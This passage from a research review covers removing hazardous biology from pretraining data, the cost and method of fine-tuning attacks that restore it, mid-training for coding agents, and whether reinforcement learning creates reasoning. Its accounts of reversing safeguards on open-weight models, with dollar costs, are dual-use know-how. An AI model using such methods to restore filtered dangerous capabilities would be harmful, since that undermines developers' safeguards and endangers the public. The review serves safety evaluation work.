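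The results behind these averages varied a lot by virus family, though. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, on which the unfiltered models were unusually good. In some other families, the filter had almost no effect on the mutation test.

The team fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences until they matched the unfiltered models of the same size. For the largest model, this took 14 to 24 exaFLOP (1 exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOP), or 12 to 20 hours on one H100 GPU, which costs 47 to 79 dollars at 4 dollars an hour. By the six-FLOP rule, that is at most about 0.4 percent of the model's pretraining compute. Recovering the ability to predict mutations took even less compute than recovering the ability to predict sequences. The restored model lost a little accuracy on other proteins, but much less than it gained on viral ones.

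Larger models took more compute to restore. Recovery took less than half an exaFLOP at 150 million parameters and 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million. Larger models also needed more tokens, even as a share of the pretraining data. In Rathi and Radford's language models, however, the share of pretraining compute needed for recovery fell with size. One difference is that the protein models all trained on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. It isn't clear which trend would apply to a frontier model.

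Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, was trained on filtered data before its release. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. Maiwald and colleagues report that James Black and colleagues (2025) later fine-tuned the model on such genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. But nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the lost ability came back.

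#### Ten thousand steps for under 100 dollars

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone could reverse the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for less than 100 dollars. This is compatible with the claim that the models resist 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, because both statements describe the same attacks. O'Brien and colleagues reported that their four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. A single full run therefore takes about 10 GPU-hours and costs about 50 dollars.

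A few hundred steps could usually undo earlier safeguards, so ten thousand steps is a long attack by comparison. O'Brien and colleagues concede that it isn't long in absolute terms, since anyone with the skill and equipment to run 100 steps could run thousands more at very little extra cost.

O'Brien and colleagues report that the models resisted attacks of up to 10,000 steps, while Maiwald and colleagues treat that number as an upper limit on the steps needed for recovery. The $50 figure is better read as the price of the longest attack anyone tried on these models than as a measured price for full recovery. An attack ten times as long would still cost only about $500 in GPU time.

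The more important gap in the estimate is the data, since Maiwald and colleagues assume that the attacker already has a suitable dataset. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to put together, and they contain only proxy material. O'Brien and colleagues expect a collection of truly dangerous documents to be harder to assemble, because experts would have to choose and check them. This obstacle hardly exists for protein models, because most of the sequences are public.

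These results also indicate that the knowledge comes from particular data, which developers can also add after pretraining. The pretraining corpus is usually the source because it is broad enough to include the relevant documents without anyone choosing them. A developer who carefully filters that corpus could still reintroduce the knowledge by including a batch of scientific papers in mid-training.

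### Facts supplied at the time of use

A model can use a fact it didn't learn in training if the fact is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues made a second test of 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when they could read the abstract. Filtering had removed facts about dangerous biology but left the models with enough general reading ability and background to use those facts.

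This matters because many deployed models can search the web. Filtering offers little protection when the missing information is easy to find, though a person could then also find it without the model. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, and adding it to a filtered model gave some protection against both fine-tuning and supplied abstracts. No combination of defenses worked when an attacker did both.

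For a closed model, the same weakness could be useful. The developer could train a filtered model and give trusted researchers access to a database of the missing information.

### Can a model work out what the filter removed?

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The models could then identify the city as Paris, although the fine-tuning data never named it. If models can do the same with dangerous science, they may be able to infer a hazardous fact from the remaining text even after a filter has removed every explicit statement of it.

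The filtering experiments show signs that models can learn filtered knowledge indirectly. With loss masking, a model can still learn something about medical words from how they affect the rest of the text. Rathi and Radford discuss this risk, citing Treutlein and colleagues. Rathi and Radford's own results fit the concern, since restoring medical knowledge took about four times as many tokens after removal as after masking. They also note that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. The facts that survived deletion in the study by Sindlinger and colleagues may be another example.

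Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model with 3 billion parameters on laboratory measurements of only non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 percent of the original gap to the unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. When the team filtered out only some viral families, performance fell mainly on those families.

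None of these models had gone through the RL that teaches recent models to reason at length before answering. A model that can work through a problem for thousands of tokens might reconstruct much more of what was filtered out from textbook biology. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering would still have some value even then, because the model would have to write out its reasoning, which gives a monitoring system more to catch.

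### What the tests leave out

WMDP-Bio measures whether a model can pick a correct fact, and O'Brien and colleagues say it doesn't measure the ability to cause harm. Someone making a weapon would also need laboratory skill, and a model that knows the facts may still be unable to provide useful help.

The team also tried to improve on filtering by mixing documents full of false biology into mid-training, expecting the model to learn the errors and score worse. Instead, the filtered models' scores often went up. False documents shouldn't teach correct facts, so the team suspects that the text made the models more familiar with biological language and better at exploiting clues in the questions. A difference of a few points on this kind of test can therefore reflect something other than knowledge. The drop to chance with the options hidden is more convincing, because hiding them leaves fewer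 clues to exploit.

Filtering also seems to work differently for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined another team's 1.7-billion-parameter models, trained with and without toxic and harmful text. The filtered version was only slightly harder to fine-tune into helping with harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. Their explanation is that a precise scientific fact appears in few documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or compliance requires no specific information and can arise from many. If they are right, evidence that hazardous knowledge comes from one part of the corpus doesn't show that willingness to help with harmful requests comes from the same part.

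### Would the results hold for a frontier model?

The largest language model in these comparisons has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The largest K2 model has more than 50 times as many parameters and had about 27 times as much pretraining data. The *Deep Ignorance* models are also weak for their size. When shown the answer options, their unfiltered model scored 43 percent on the reduced set of biology questions, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a slightly larger open model, scored 65 percent.

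Filtering may become more effective with scale, since its effect grew with model size both in Rathi and Radford's models and in the protein models. But no filter catches everything, and larger models are also better at learning from a few examples. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if a sufficiently capable model learned dangerous material from the few passages that got through. They also found that even small increases in labelling errors made filtering noticeably worse, although removing more text could compensate. O'Brien is more pessimistic, arguing in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that aggressive filtering may work for a while but won't hold up as models improve, and that companies should not treat it as a robust safeguard for open weights.

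Developers do filter the pretraining data of their frontier models, but outsiders learn little from it. OpenAI disclosed that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of its 2025 open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such disclosures and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. Without an unfiltered version of the same model for comparison, outsiders can't tell from a low score on dangerous biology whether the filter worked. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, whose idea led to *Deep Ignorance*, complained that the large companies have the resources for such experiments but keep their pretraining secret.

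## What do mid-training and long-context extension add?

Mid-training makes models better at long practical tasks, such as fixing bugs in large programs or searching the web for an obscure fact. The gain is often only a few points once a model has also had a lot of SFT. Long-context extension seems to add little skill by itself and mainly to let a model apply its existing skills to longer inputs. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests of ordinary software work, with some from web search, tool use and mathematics.

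### Why developers add the stage

Developers keep pretraining sequences short to save compute, so some of the best material for teaching software work doesn't fit in them. A code repository (all the files that make up a program), its change history or a record of an agent's session can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Pretraining corpora also contain almost no agent sessions.

A separate stage lets developers train on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and agent sessions while keeping SFT short. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* cites three papers which found that very long SFT can reduce how much a model later gains from RL. The NVIDIA team says it has seen this in its own training, but it doesn't publish the data.

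### NVIDIA's recipe

The NVIDIA team published its recipe in October 2026. It mid-trained two models from its Nemotron family on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, using this mixture:

| Data | Share of tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 40.8% | Changes to public programs, with problem reports, discussion and the surrounding code |
| Repositories | 20.0% | Whole programs, with connected files placed together |
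| Replay | 20.0% | Data from the last phase of pretraining |
| Agent traces | 10.0% | Over a million sessions from more than ten agent programs |
| Long-context data | 5.0% | Further long documents |
| Edit histories | 3.0% | Edits across several files, and the successive versions of single files |
| Logs | 1.2% | Output from computer systems and automated software builds |

The replay doesn't always stop the model from losing older abilities. In a test of learning rates, 100 billion tokens of mid-training at the highest rate cut the smaller model's score on MATH-500, a set of math problems, from 79.7 to 61.7 percent.

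In the agent traces, the team trained the model to predict the agent's actions but not the replies from its tools, such as the contents of a file. In a comparison that used an earlier version of the SFT data, a model trained this way fixed 37.8 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked subset of SWE-bench, while a model that also learned to predict the replies fixed 27.5 percent.

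In the main experiment, the team mid-trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 500 billion tokens. It then gave the mid-trained model and the original the same SFT on 100 billion tokens. The mid-trained model scored 64.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 60.7 for the original. It scored 62.8 against 55.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages, and 35.5 against 32.0 on the harder SWE-bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, it gained only one point, which could easily be noise.

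In the shorter, 100-billion-token runs described earlier, agent traces accounted for most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified, though they made up only a tenth of the data. They also did so on Multilingual, where mid-training added 3.7 points with traces and 1.2 without.

The traces helped much more when the team changed the harness, the program that relays an agent's commands to a computer and returns the results. Across six harnesses, the model averaged 48.1 percent on SWE-bench Verified with no mid-training, 49.9 percent after mid-training without traces and 59.8 percent after mid-training with them. A test in one familiar harness can therefore understate what mid-training adds. The traces came from many agent programs, but the team didn't test whether that variety caused the gain.

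Results for the larger model, the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Super, were less consistent. After 280 billion tokens of mid-training and the same SFT, it scored 15.7 percent, up from 11.7, on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks written from scratch. Its score rose by 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified but fell by 1.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 2.1 on SWE-bench Pro. Scores for this model vary between repeat runs by about two points on DeepSWE and one on Verified and Pro.

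The team ran each comparison only once. It also didn't test whether the same number of extra tokens in pretraining or SFT would have helped as much, so some of the gain may come simply from training on more tokens.

A smaller experiment controls for the amount of mid-training. Sun, Li and Cheng (2026), in *SPT*, mid-trained models on about 350 million tokens of three kinds of data: general text, agent sessions, and "skills", which are packages of written instructions for AI agents. They then fine-tuned each model to call software tools. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoint, averaged over four tests of tool use and five repeat runs.

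| Mid-training data | Average tool-use score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5 |
| General text | 33.3 |
| Agent sessions | 44.1 |
| Written skills | 53.5 |

Written instructions worked better here than recorded sessions, which means agent skills can come from documents that contain no agent activity. Someone searching a corpus for the source of such a skill would need to check more than the recorded sessions.

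### How much of the gain survives later fine-tuning?

The size of the gain depends a lot on the SFT that follows. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) mid-trained the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on about 150 billion tokens. About 70 billion came from real code changes on GitHub, and the rest came from four passes over 20 billion tokens of synthetic reasoning and agent-style interactions.

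They then fine-tuned four versions of the model (the base model, the mid-trained model, and the versions after further SFT and after RL) on varying numbers of agent sessions. The mid-trained version scored below the two later ones with almost no sessions, but had roughly caught up after 200. The base model needed about 400 million tokens of agent sessions to reach its best score, and the version after RL matched that score with about 8 million. This 48-fold reduction is due to the whole training recipe, including but not limited to mid-training.

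*daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes a similar experiment on the same base model with about half as much mid-training data. Most of the data, 68.6 billion tokens, came from pull requests. The team rearranged each one to resemble the order of the work, with the problem first, then the relevant files, then the edits. Another 3.1 billion tokens came from sessions in which a different model, GLM-4.6, worked on real code and received the results of its tests.

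The team tried two kinds of SFT. The weaker used a public set of about 5,000 agent sessions, and the stronger used 18,500 successful sessions from the team's own collection. These are the scores on SWE-bench Verified:

| Mid-training of the 72B model | After weaker SFT | After stronger SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 56.6 |
| Pull requests | 46.4 | 58.2 |
| Pull requests and agent sessions | not reported | 58.5 |
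| Kimi-Dev's mid-training, without RL | about 46 | not reported |
| Kimi-Dev's mid-training, with RL | 48.6 | 56.2 |

Mid-training on pull requests added 8.4 points with the weaker SFT but only 1.6 with the stronger. Kimi-Dev's advantage disappeared. At least on this test, good SFT data can evidently provide much of the same benefit as mid-training.

NVIDIA's results only partly fit this pattern. In its 100-billion-token run, the gain from mid-training on Multilingual shrank from 8.2 points after 33 billion tokens of SFT to 3.7 points after 100 billion, while the gain on Verified grew from 0.8 points to 3.8.

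The effect of mid-training also varies for agents that search the web. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (Su, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) describes AgentFounder, a model mid-trained on about 300 billion tokens. Much of the data consisted of plans and search requests that language models wrote without running any searches, which made it cheap to produce. The researchers then fine-tuned the model separately on three sets of SFT data. Depending on the set, mid-training raised scores on the English version of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, by 4.5, 11.3 or 14.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the gains with the same three sets were 6.9, 4.5 and 1.0 points, so the gain was smallest with the set that gave the largest gain on BrowseComp.

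Some developers use far more mid-training data. *GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents an open model for software engineering by agents. According to the NVIDIA paper, GLM-5's mid-training used about 1.55 trillion tokens and gradually longer sequences. About 160 billion of those tokens came from roughly 10 million pairs of problem reports and pull requests. These figures show how large mid-training has become, but not how much it improved the model.

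### Why the same RL worked on Qwen but not on Llama

Mid-training can also determine whether RL works. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the same RL on mathematics problems to two base models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Qwen improved substantially, and its correct answers grew steadily longer. Llama hardly improved and got worse on one test. It tended to write an answer box immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit.

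The researchers suspected a difference in pretraining, but the developers of these models hadn't disclosed enough about their data to check. So they tried to fix Llama with mid-training. After training on 20 billion tokens from a high-quality collection of mathematical web pages, Llama gained much more from RL. After training on the same amount from another collection, it gained little and went back to repeating itself, although the two versions had scored almost the same before RL.

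The full recipe used 200 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages, followed by 20 billion that included worked solutions. After RL, the 3-billion-parameter version trained on long solutions did about as well as Qwen2.5 of the same size.

This shows that the right data could fix Llama's problem, but it doesn't prove that Qwen's developers had used similar data. Llama's problem may have been that it produced too few good attempts for RL to reward. It solved 7.4 percent of MATH-500 problems before mid-training and 22.4 percent after the first 200 billion tokens. But Wang and colleagues tested the effect on RL only in mathematics and only in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

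There is less evidence of this kind for software agents. The NVIDIA team ran 20 steps of RL on its smaller model with and without mid-training. The mid-trained version kept its two-point lead on SWE-bench Verified, but the run was too short to show whether mid-training increases the gain from RL. The team also cites a finding by the developers of Composer 2, a coding model, that further pretraining on code improved results after RL.

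### Testing a model straight after mid-training

If developers test a model right after mid-training to catch dangerous skills early, a low score isn't very reassuring, because the test can miss differences that appear only after RL. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, checkpoints after 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training scored about the same before RL, but the later one scored higher after both went through RL.

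High scores can also mislead. In one of NVIDIA's quick tests, the model must produce the final version of a file from its full edit history. The smaller Nemotron model got none of the 198 files exactly right before mid-training and 26.8 percent after 500 billion tokens. But another version reached 29.8 percent after only 10 billion tokens, because half of its data consisted of edit histories and similar material, so it had practised something very close to the test. All four of NVIDIA's quick measures improved with mid-training, although, as noted earlier, they did not reliably predict results after SFT.

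A better approach is to fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint on agent sessions and then test that copy for the dangerous skill. NVIDIA's short version of SFT uses 33 billion tokens, about 7 percent of the number in its longest mid-training run. This test can still give too low an estimate. Mid-training added only 0.8 points on SWE-bench Verified when measured after the short SFT, compared with 3.8 points after full SFT.

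Some models can already work as agents after mid-training. The 72-billion-parameter *daVinci-Dev* model fixed 54.8 percent of the SWE-bench Verified bugs right after mid-training on Python pull requests and agent sessions. Supervised fine-tuning raised that to only 57.8 percent. A developer who tested only the finished model would have missed how capable the mid-trained checkpoint was.

That result also shows that a stage's name can indicate little about the data used in it. The mid-training data included the successful sessions that the team later used for SFT, which most people would call fine-tuning data, and the model saw them three times during mid-training.

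No published study appears to measure a hazardous capability in the same model just before and just after mid-training. The work by O'Brien and colleagues on filtering dangerous biology is probably the closest, but they didn't test the effect of mid-training separately. Fixing bugs requires some abilities that an attacker needs, such as understanding unfamiliar code and learning from failed attempts. A gain in bug fixing is therefore a good reason to test for cyber skills, though it doesn't measure how much those skills improved.

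Mid-training on code seems unlikely to add much hazardous scientific capability. The *daVinci-Dev* model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose only from 43.3 to 44.9 percent, while its score on a simple programming test rose by 12 points. Mid-training on scientific papers could have a very different effect.

### Does a longer context teach the model anything?

The most direct evidence comes from two checkpoints of NVIDIA's smaller model. The team had pretrained one on sequences of 8,000 tokens and extended the other to a million. Neither had gone through the new mid-training stage. After the same SFT, they scored almost identically:

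| Test | 8,000-token checkpoint | Million-token checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 59.7 | 60.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.9 | 55.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 22.9 | 22.6 |

So the extension didn't make the model noticeably better at software tasks. But the SFT itself used sequences of 256,000 tokens, which may have trained the shorter-context model to handle long inputs. We can't tell from the comparison how the two models would have done after SFT on short sequences.

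A model can quickly lose and regain the ability to use very long inputs. NVIDIA's larger model scored 79.9 on RULER, a test of long-input use, at a length of one million tokens. After 25 billion tokens of mid-training on shorter sequences, it scored 33.0. A further 9 billion tokens of long-context data brought the score back to 81.0. This recovery looks more like readjusting to a different input length than learning a complicated skill, although learning to use a million tokens for the first time might take longer.

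Mid-training also helped the model make better use of its existing context window. On SWE-bench Pro, NVIDIA's smaller model filled its 256,000-token context in 91 of 2,193 attempts without mid-training, and in only 13 after mid-training on 500 billion tokens. Both versions had the same limit, so the mid-trained model must have filled it less often because it used fewer tokens.

Similarly, according to the NVIDIA team, Sapronov and Glukhov (2025) found that training on whole repositories improved code completion mostly by getting the model used to longer inputs, and that how the files were arranged mattered less. But Staniszewski and colleagues, whom the team also cites, found that placing related documents together made models better at using long inputs.

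The best evidence that models can learn something from longer sequences comes from AgentFounder. Su and colleagues trained one version on 50 billion tokens in sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, which cut off some longer sessions. They trained another on the same number of tokens but added a stage with sequences of up to 128,000 tokens, which could hold long sessions in full. The second version scored 35.5 percent on BrowseComp, compared with 31.4 percent for the first.

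The longer sequences may have helped only because they included the ends of the sessions. The difference could also be partly noise. The main AgentFounder base model, trained on the same SFT data, also scored 31.4 percent, despite the much larger mid-training run in the published recipe.

Models can learn tool use from short sequences. Sun and colleagues used blocks of only 4,096 tokens, and *daVinci-Dev* discarded reconstructed pull requests longer than 32,000 tokens but tested its models with a 128,000-token context. A model may therefore learn every step of a dangerous task before its context is long enough to complete it. A developer who tests the model only before the extension could miss its ability to complete the task afterward.

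## Does reinforcement learning create reasoning ability or sharpen it?

Reinforcement learning (RL) can both create reasoning ability and sharpen it, and which it does seems to depend on what the model could already do. RL mostly makes success more frequent on problems that the base model already solves once in a hundred attempts. When problems are slightly too hard for the base model, RL can teach it to combine skills in ways it almost never managed before. There is little evidence that RL can teach a skill when the model lacks the simpler skills that make it up.

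None of this research measures a hazardous capability. Nearly all of it uses mathematics, code and puzzles, because a program can check the final answer and set the reward.

### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions that other teams had trained with RL. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every test when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

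The team also ran its own RL training. Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 fell. RL made the model more reliable on some problems, but it no longer solved others that it had previously solved within 256 attempts.

A base model might do well over many attempts by guessing, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model could still solve. The base model had answered 25 such questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and had used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of them. The same crossover appeared on programming problems, where guesses very rarely pass the software tests.

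In another check, the base model and its RL version each wrote 16 answers to two competition problems. The researchers computed the base model's perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token) on each answer. The RL version's answers were among those the base model was most likely to write. This fits the idea that RL selects from what the base model can already do, though two problems are a very small sample.

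Six RL algorithms gave nearly the same result. With each one, the trained model's single-attempt accuracy was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change this result, and suggested that training with many rounds of interaction might.

### The "invisible leash"

The mathematics of RL gives some reason to expect this pattern. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, write the quantity that training maximises as the average of

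R(x, y) − (1/β) log( π(y|x) / q(y|x) ).

Here q is the base model, π is the model in training, and R is 1 if y is a correct answer to question x and 0 otherwise. The second term penalizes moving away from the base model, though some recipes leave this term out. For a single question, the best possible π(y|x) is proportional to q(y|x) · e^(βR). If the base model succeeds with probability s, RL therefore multiplies its odds of success, s/(1 − s), by e^β, which leaves odds of zero at zero.

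Every possible answer has some probability above zero. But if a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts will include a success only about 0.16 percent of the time, so RL almost never has anything to reward. In practice, how often the base model already succeeds on a problem limits what RL can teach it, and the model's average score doesn't show that limit.

The derivation is incomplete because it treats each question separately. In a real network, every question uses the same weights, so practice on easy problems can change the odds of solving hard ones. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how large this effect is.

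Wu and colleagues compared which questions a model solves at least once before and after training. In one comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics dataset with RL and with SFT. With 256 attempts per question, the RL-trained model solved fewer questions than the base model on four of six tests, while the SFT-trained model solved at least as many as the base model on all six. On Minerva, the RL-trained model scored higher than the SFT-trained one with one attempt (40.8 percent to 36.0) but lower with 256 (55.2 percent to 66.9). So further training doesn't inevitably narrow the range of questions a model can solve.

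### Rewards that carry no information

If RL can improve a model without rewards that indicate which answers are right, the ability must have come from somewhere else. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500, with progressively worse rewards.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
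| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Part of the explanation is that RL reinforced the model's habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning. Before RL, 65 percent of its answers contained such code, although the model could not run it. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the others. After RL with any of the spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose to around 90 percent or more.

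In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping to explain how random rewards can favour a habit. Clipping is a feature of common RL algorithms that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the current probability, so if it is 20 percent, a token at 2 percent can rise only to 2.4 percent, but one at 85 percent can rise to 100 without reaching the limit. Without clipping, the random pushes up and down would cancel out on average, but with it they favour whatever the model already tends to do.

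*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes two challenges to the clipping explanation. One is that the clipping effect is too small to matter, and that stronger models outside the Qwen family also gain from random rewards. The other is contamination, meaning that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8 percent. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that random rewards make Qwen retrieve memorised answers.

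If contamination explains the results, the experiment is weaker evidence about reasoning than it first appeared. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Llama and OLMo 2 models also gained little or got worse with spurious rewards. The safest conclusion is that a large gain after RL on a familiar test, in a single family of models, is poor evidence that RL taught the model anything.

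### Longer RL

ProRL, a training method from NVIDIA, is the best-known challenge to the sharpening view. Its developers argued in 2025 that a model trained with RL for long enough can solve problems the base model fails at even with a great many attempts.

They began with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from a much stronger one. To keep the model improving over a long run, they set separate limits on raising and lowering a token's probability. They also penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy, but regularly replaced that copy with the current model so that it could keep changing.

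The results varied considerably with the number of attempts. Wu and colleagues report that RL raised accuracy on a graph-colouring puzzle from 12 to 96 percent at one attempt, but the models before and after RL both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the RL model scored 28 percent at one attempt, compared with 4 percent for the model before RL, but at 1,024 attempts it scored 30 percent, compared with 40 percent. On three other kinds of puzzle, the RL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

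Across 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the base model never solved and failed 175 that the base model had solved. Thirty-nine of the 48 newly solved questions were outside mathematics. Four of the eight people who did this count had also worked on ProRL, so bias against ProRL is an unlikely explanation for the result.

Chance alone would move questions in both directions about equally, so it can't explain 175 against 48. Lucky guesses might explain some of the gap, because the base model's final answers varied much more than the RL model's, so over thousands of attempts it made more distinct guesses at each question. Even so, ProRL supports a modest version of the creation view, in which long RL adds a few abilities but removes more.

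### Teaching a model to combine functions

Familiar benchmarks make it hard to know what the base model had already learned. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing 25 functions that transform a string of letters and giving them meaningless names such as func_16.

They taught the functions to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct one at a time. The model first solved problems with the definitions visible. The team then fine-tuned it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each function did. In the next stage, the model saw problems such as func_2(func_16(x)) without definitions and received a reward only for the right final string. The test used functions that had not appeared in this stage.

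| Training in the next stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The model trained on pairs also reached about 15 percent on chains of four functions, up from 1 percent. It had learned a general skill for combining functions, which it could apply to functions it had never practised combining. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, if the model already knew the basic operations.

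The starting model already had about 5 percent accuracy on three functions, so RL may only have sharpened an existing ability there. But RL also raised pass@k on harder chains, where the starting model scored close to zero even with many attempts. Yuan and colleagues suspect that tests of mixed difficulty hide such gains because the base model can already solve most of the problems in them, which leaves RL little room to improve the score.

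### Varying every stage in turn

The two camps had studied different tasks and models, so nobody could tell which difference mattered. Zhang and colleagues could test this with the small synthetic pipeline described earlier.

Each word problem comes from a graph in which every arithmetic operation is a link between quantities, so the number of operations measures the difficulty. The same graph can become a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. An answer counts as correct only if every step and the final number are right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

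#### RL at four levels of difficulty

The team pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. With 128 attempts per problem, the model solved nearly all problems in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. The team then trained four copies with RL on 200,000 examples each. One copy was trained on problems with 7 to 10 operations, one on 9 to 12, one on 11 to 14 and one on 17 to 20.

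On problems within the pretraining range, every copy improved with one attempt but none improved with 128, which is the sharpening result. Beyond that range, RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42 points. It helped even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were harder than any this copy had practised. The gains vanished when the practice problems were so easy that the model had nothing to learn, or so hard that it had almost no successes to learn from. Zhang and colleagues call the useful range of difficulty the model's "edge of competence".

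#### How much exposure does RL need?

In another experiment, the team changed the pretraining data and kept the RL the same. During pretraining, the model saw problems of all difficulties in setting A but only the simplest ones, with two operations, in setting B. The team varied the share of these simple B problems. RL then used equal amounts of problems from both settings, with up to 20 operations.

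When pretraining included no B problems, or only 0.1 percent, RL did not transfer the skill to setting B. With 1 percent it did, even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points. Many of the correct solutions to the harder problems had structures unlike those in setting A, so the model wasn't just reusing old solutions with new nouns.

#### Splitting the compute with mid-training

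In the last comparison of stages, the team divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. They estimate that each RL problem takes as much compute as about 20,500 tokens of mid-training, because the model writes six long attempts.

Spending a fifth of the compute on RL gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, spending four fifths on RL worked better. Mid-training plus RL beat RL alone by 10.8 percent on these hardest problems. Here mid-training supplied examples of longer solutions, and RL extended them. *OctoThinker* similarly found that mid-training determined whether Llama could benefit from RL.

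### Why both camps can be right

These results fit most of the earlier evidence. Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics and programming, which developers cover heavily in pretraining, and found that reinforcement learning sharpened existing ability. Yuan and colleagues tested combinations of functions that no corpus contains, and found that it created new ability. ProRL did better outside mathematics than within it, as this account also predicts.

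This explanation still comes from a very small model. K2, described earlier, has 3,750 times as many parameters. Zhang and colleagues' models had learned only arithmetic stories, whereas a frontier model might make up for a missing skill with something related from elsewhere in its training data. The RL runs were also short. The harder problems needed only longer chains of familiar operations, so the experiment can't show whether RL could discover a new operation.

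### Do the results hold for larger models and longer training?

Much longer training has produced stronger evidence that reinforcement learning creates reasoning ability, though in another artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on single rewriting rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens. On the hardest problems, applying one rule at a time exceeded this limit.

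In the two hardest groups, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. The researchers knew every rule, so they could trace how the model improved. For roughly the first 5,000 training iterations, it mainly got better at applying single rules. Then it began merging several rules into one valid step, and by about iteration 12,500 these merged steps outnumbered single-rule steps. Researchers who stopped training earlier could have missed the merging and concluded that RL only sharpens existing ability.

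Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts worked less well than RL, because some of those attempts reached the right letter through an invalid step, which the model then copied. RL was less prone to this because it also discourages steps that appear mostly in failed attempts. The token limit caused part of the original failure, since the pretrained model might have solved more problems with room to write every step. But the team found a similar result when Qwen3-4B, a much larger model, was given logic circuits to simplify. After RL, it produced valid short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before.

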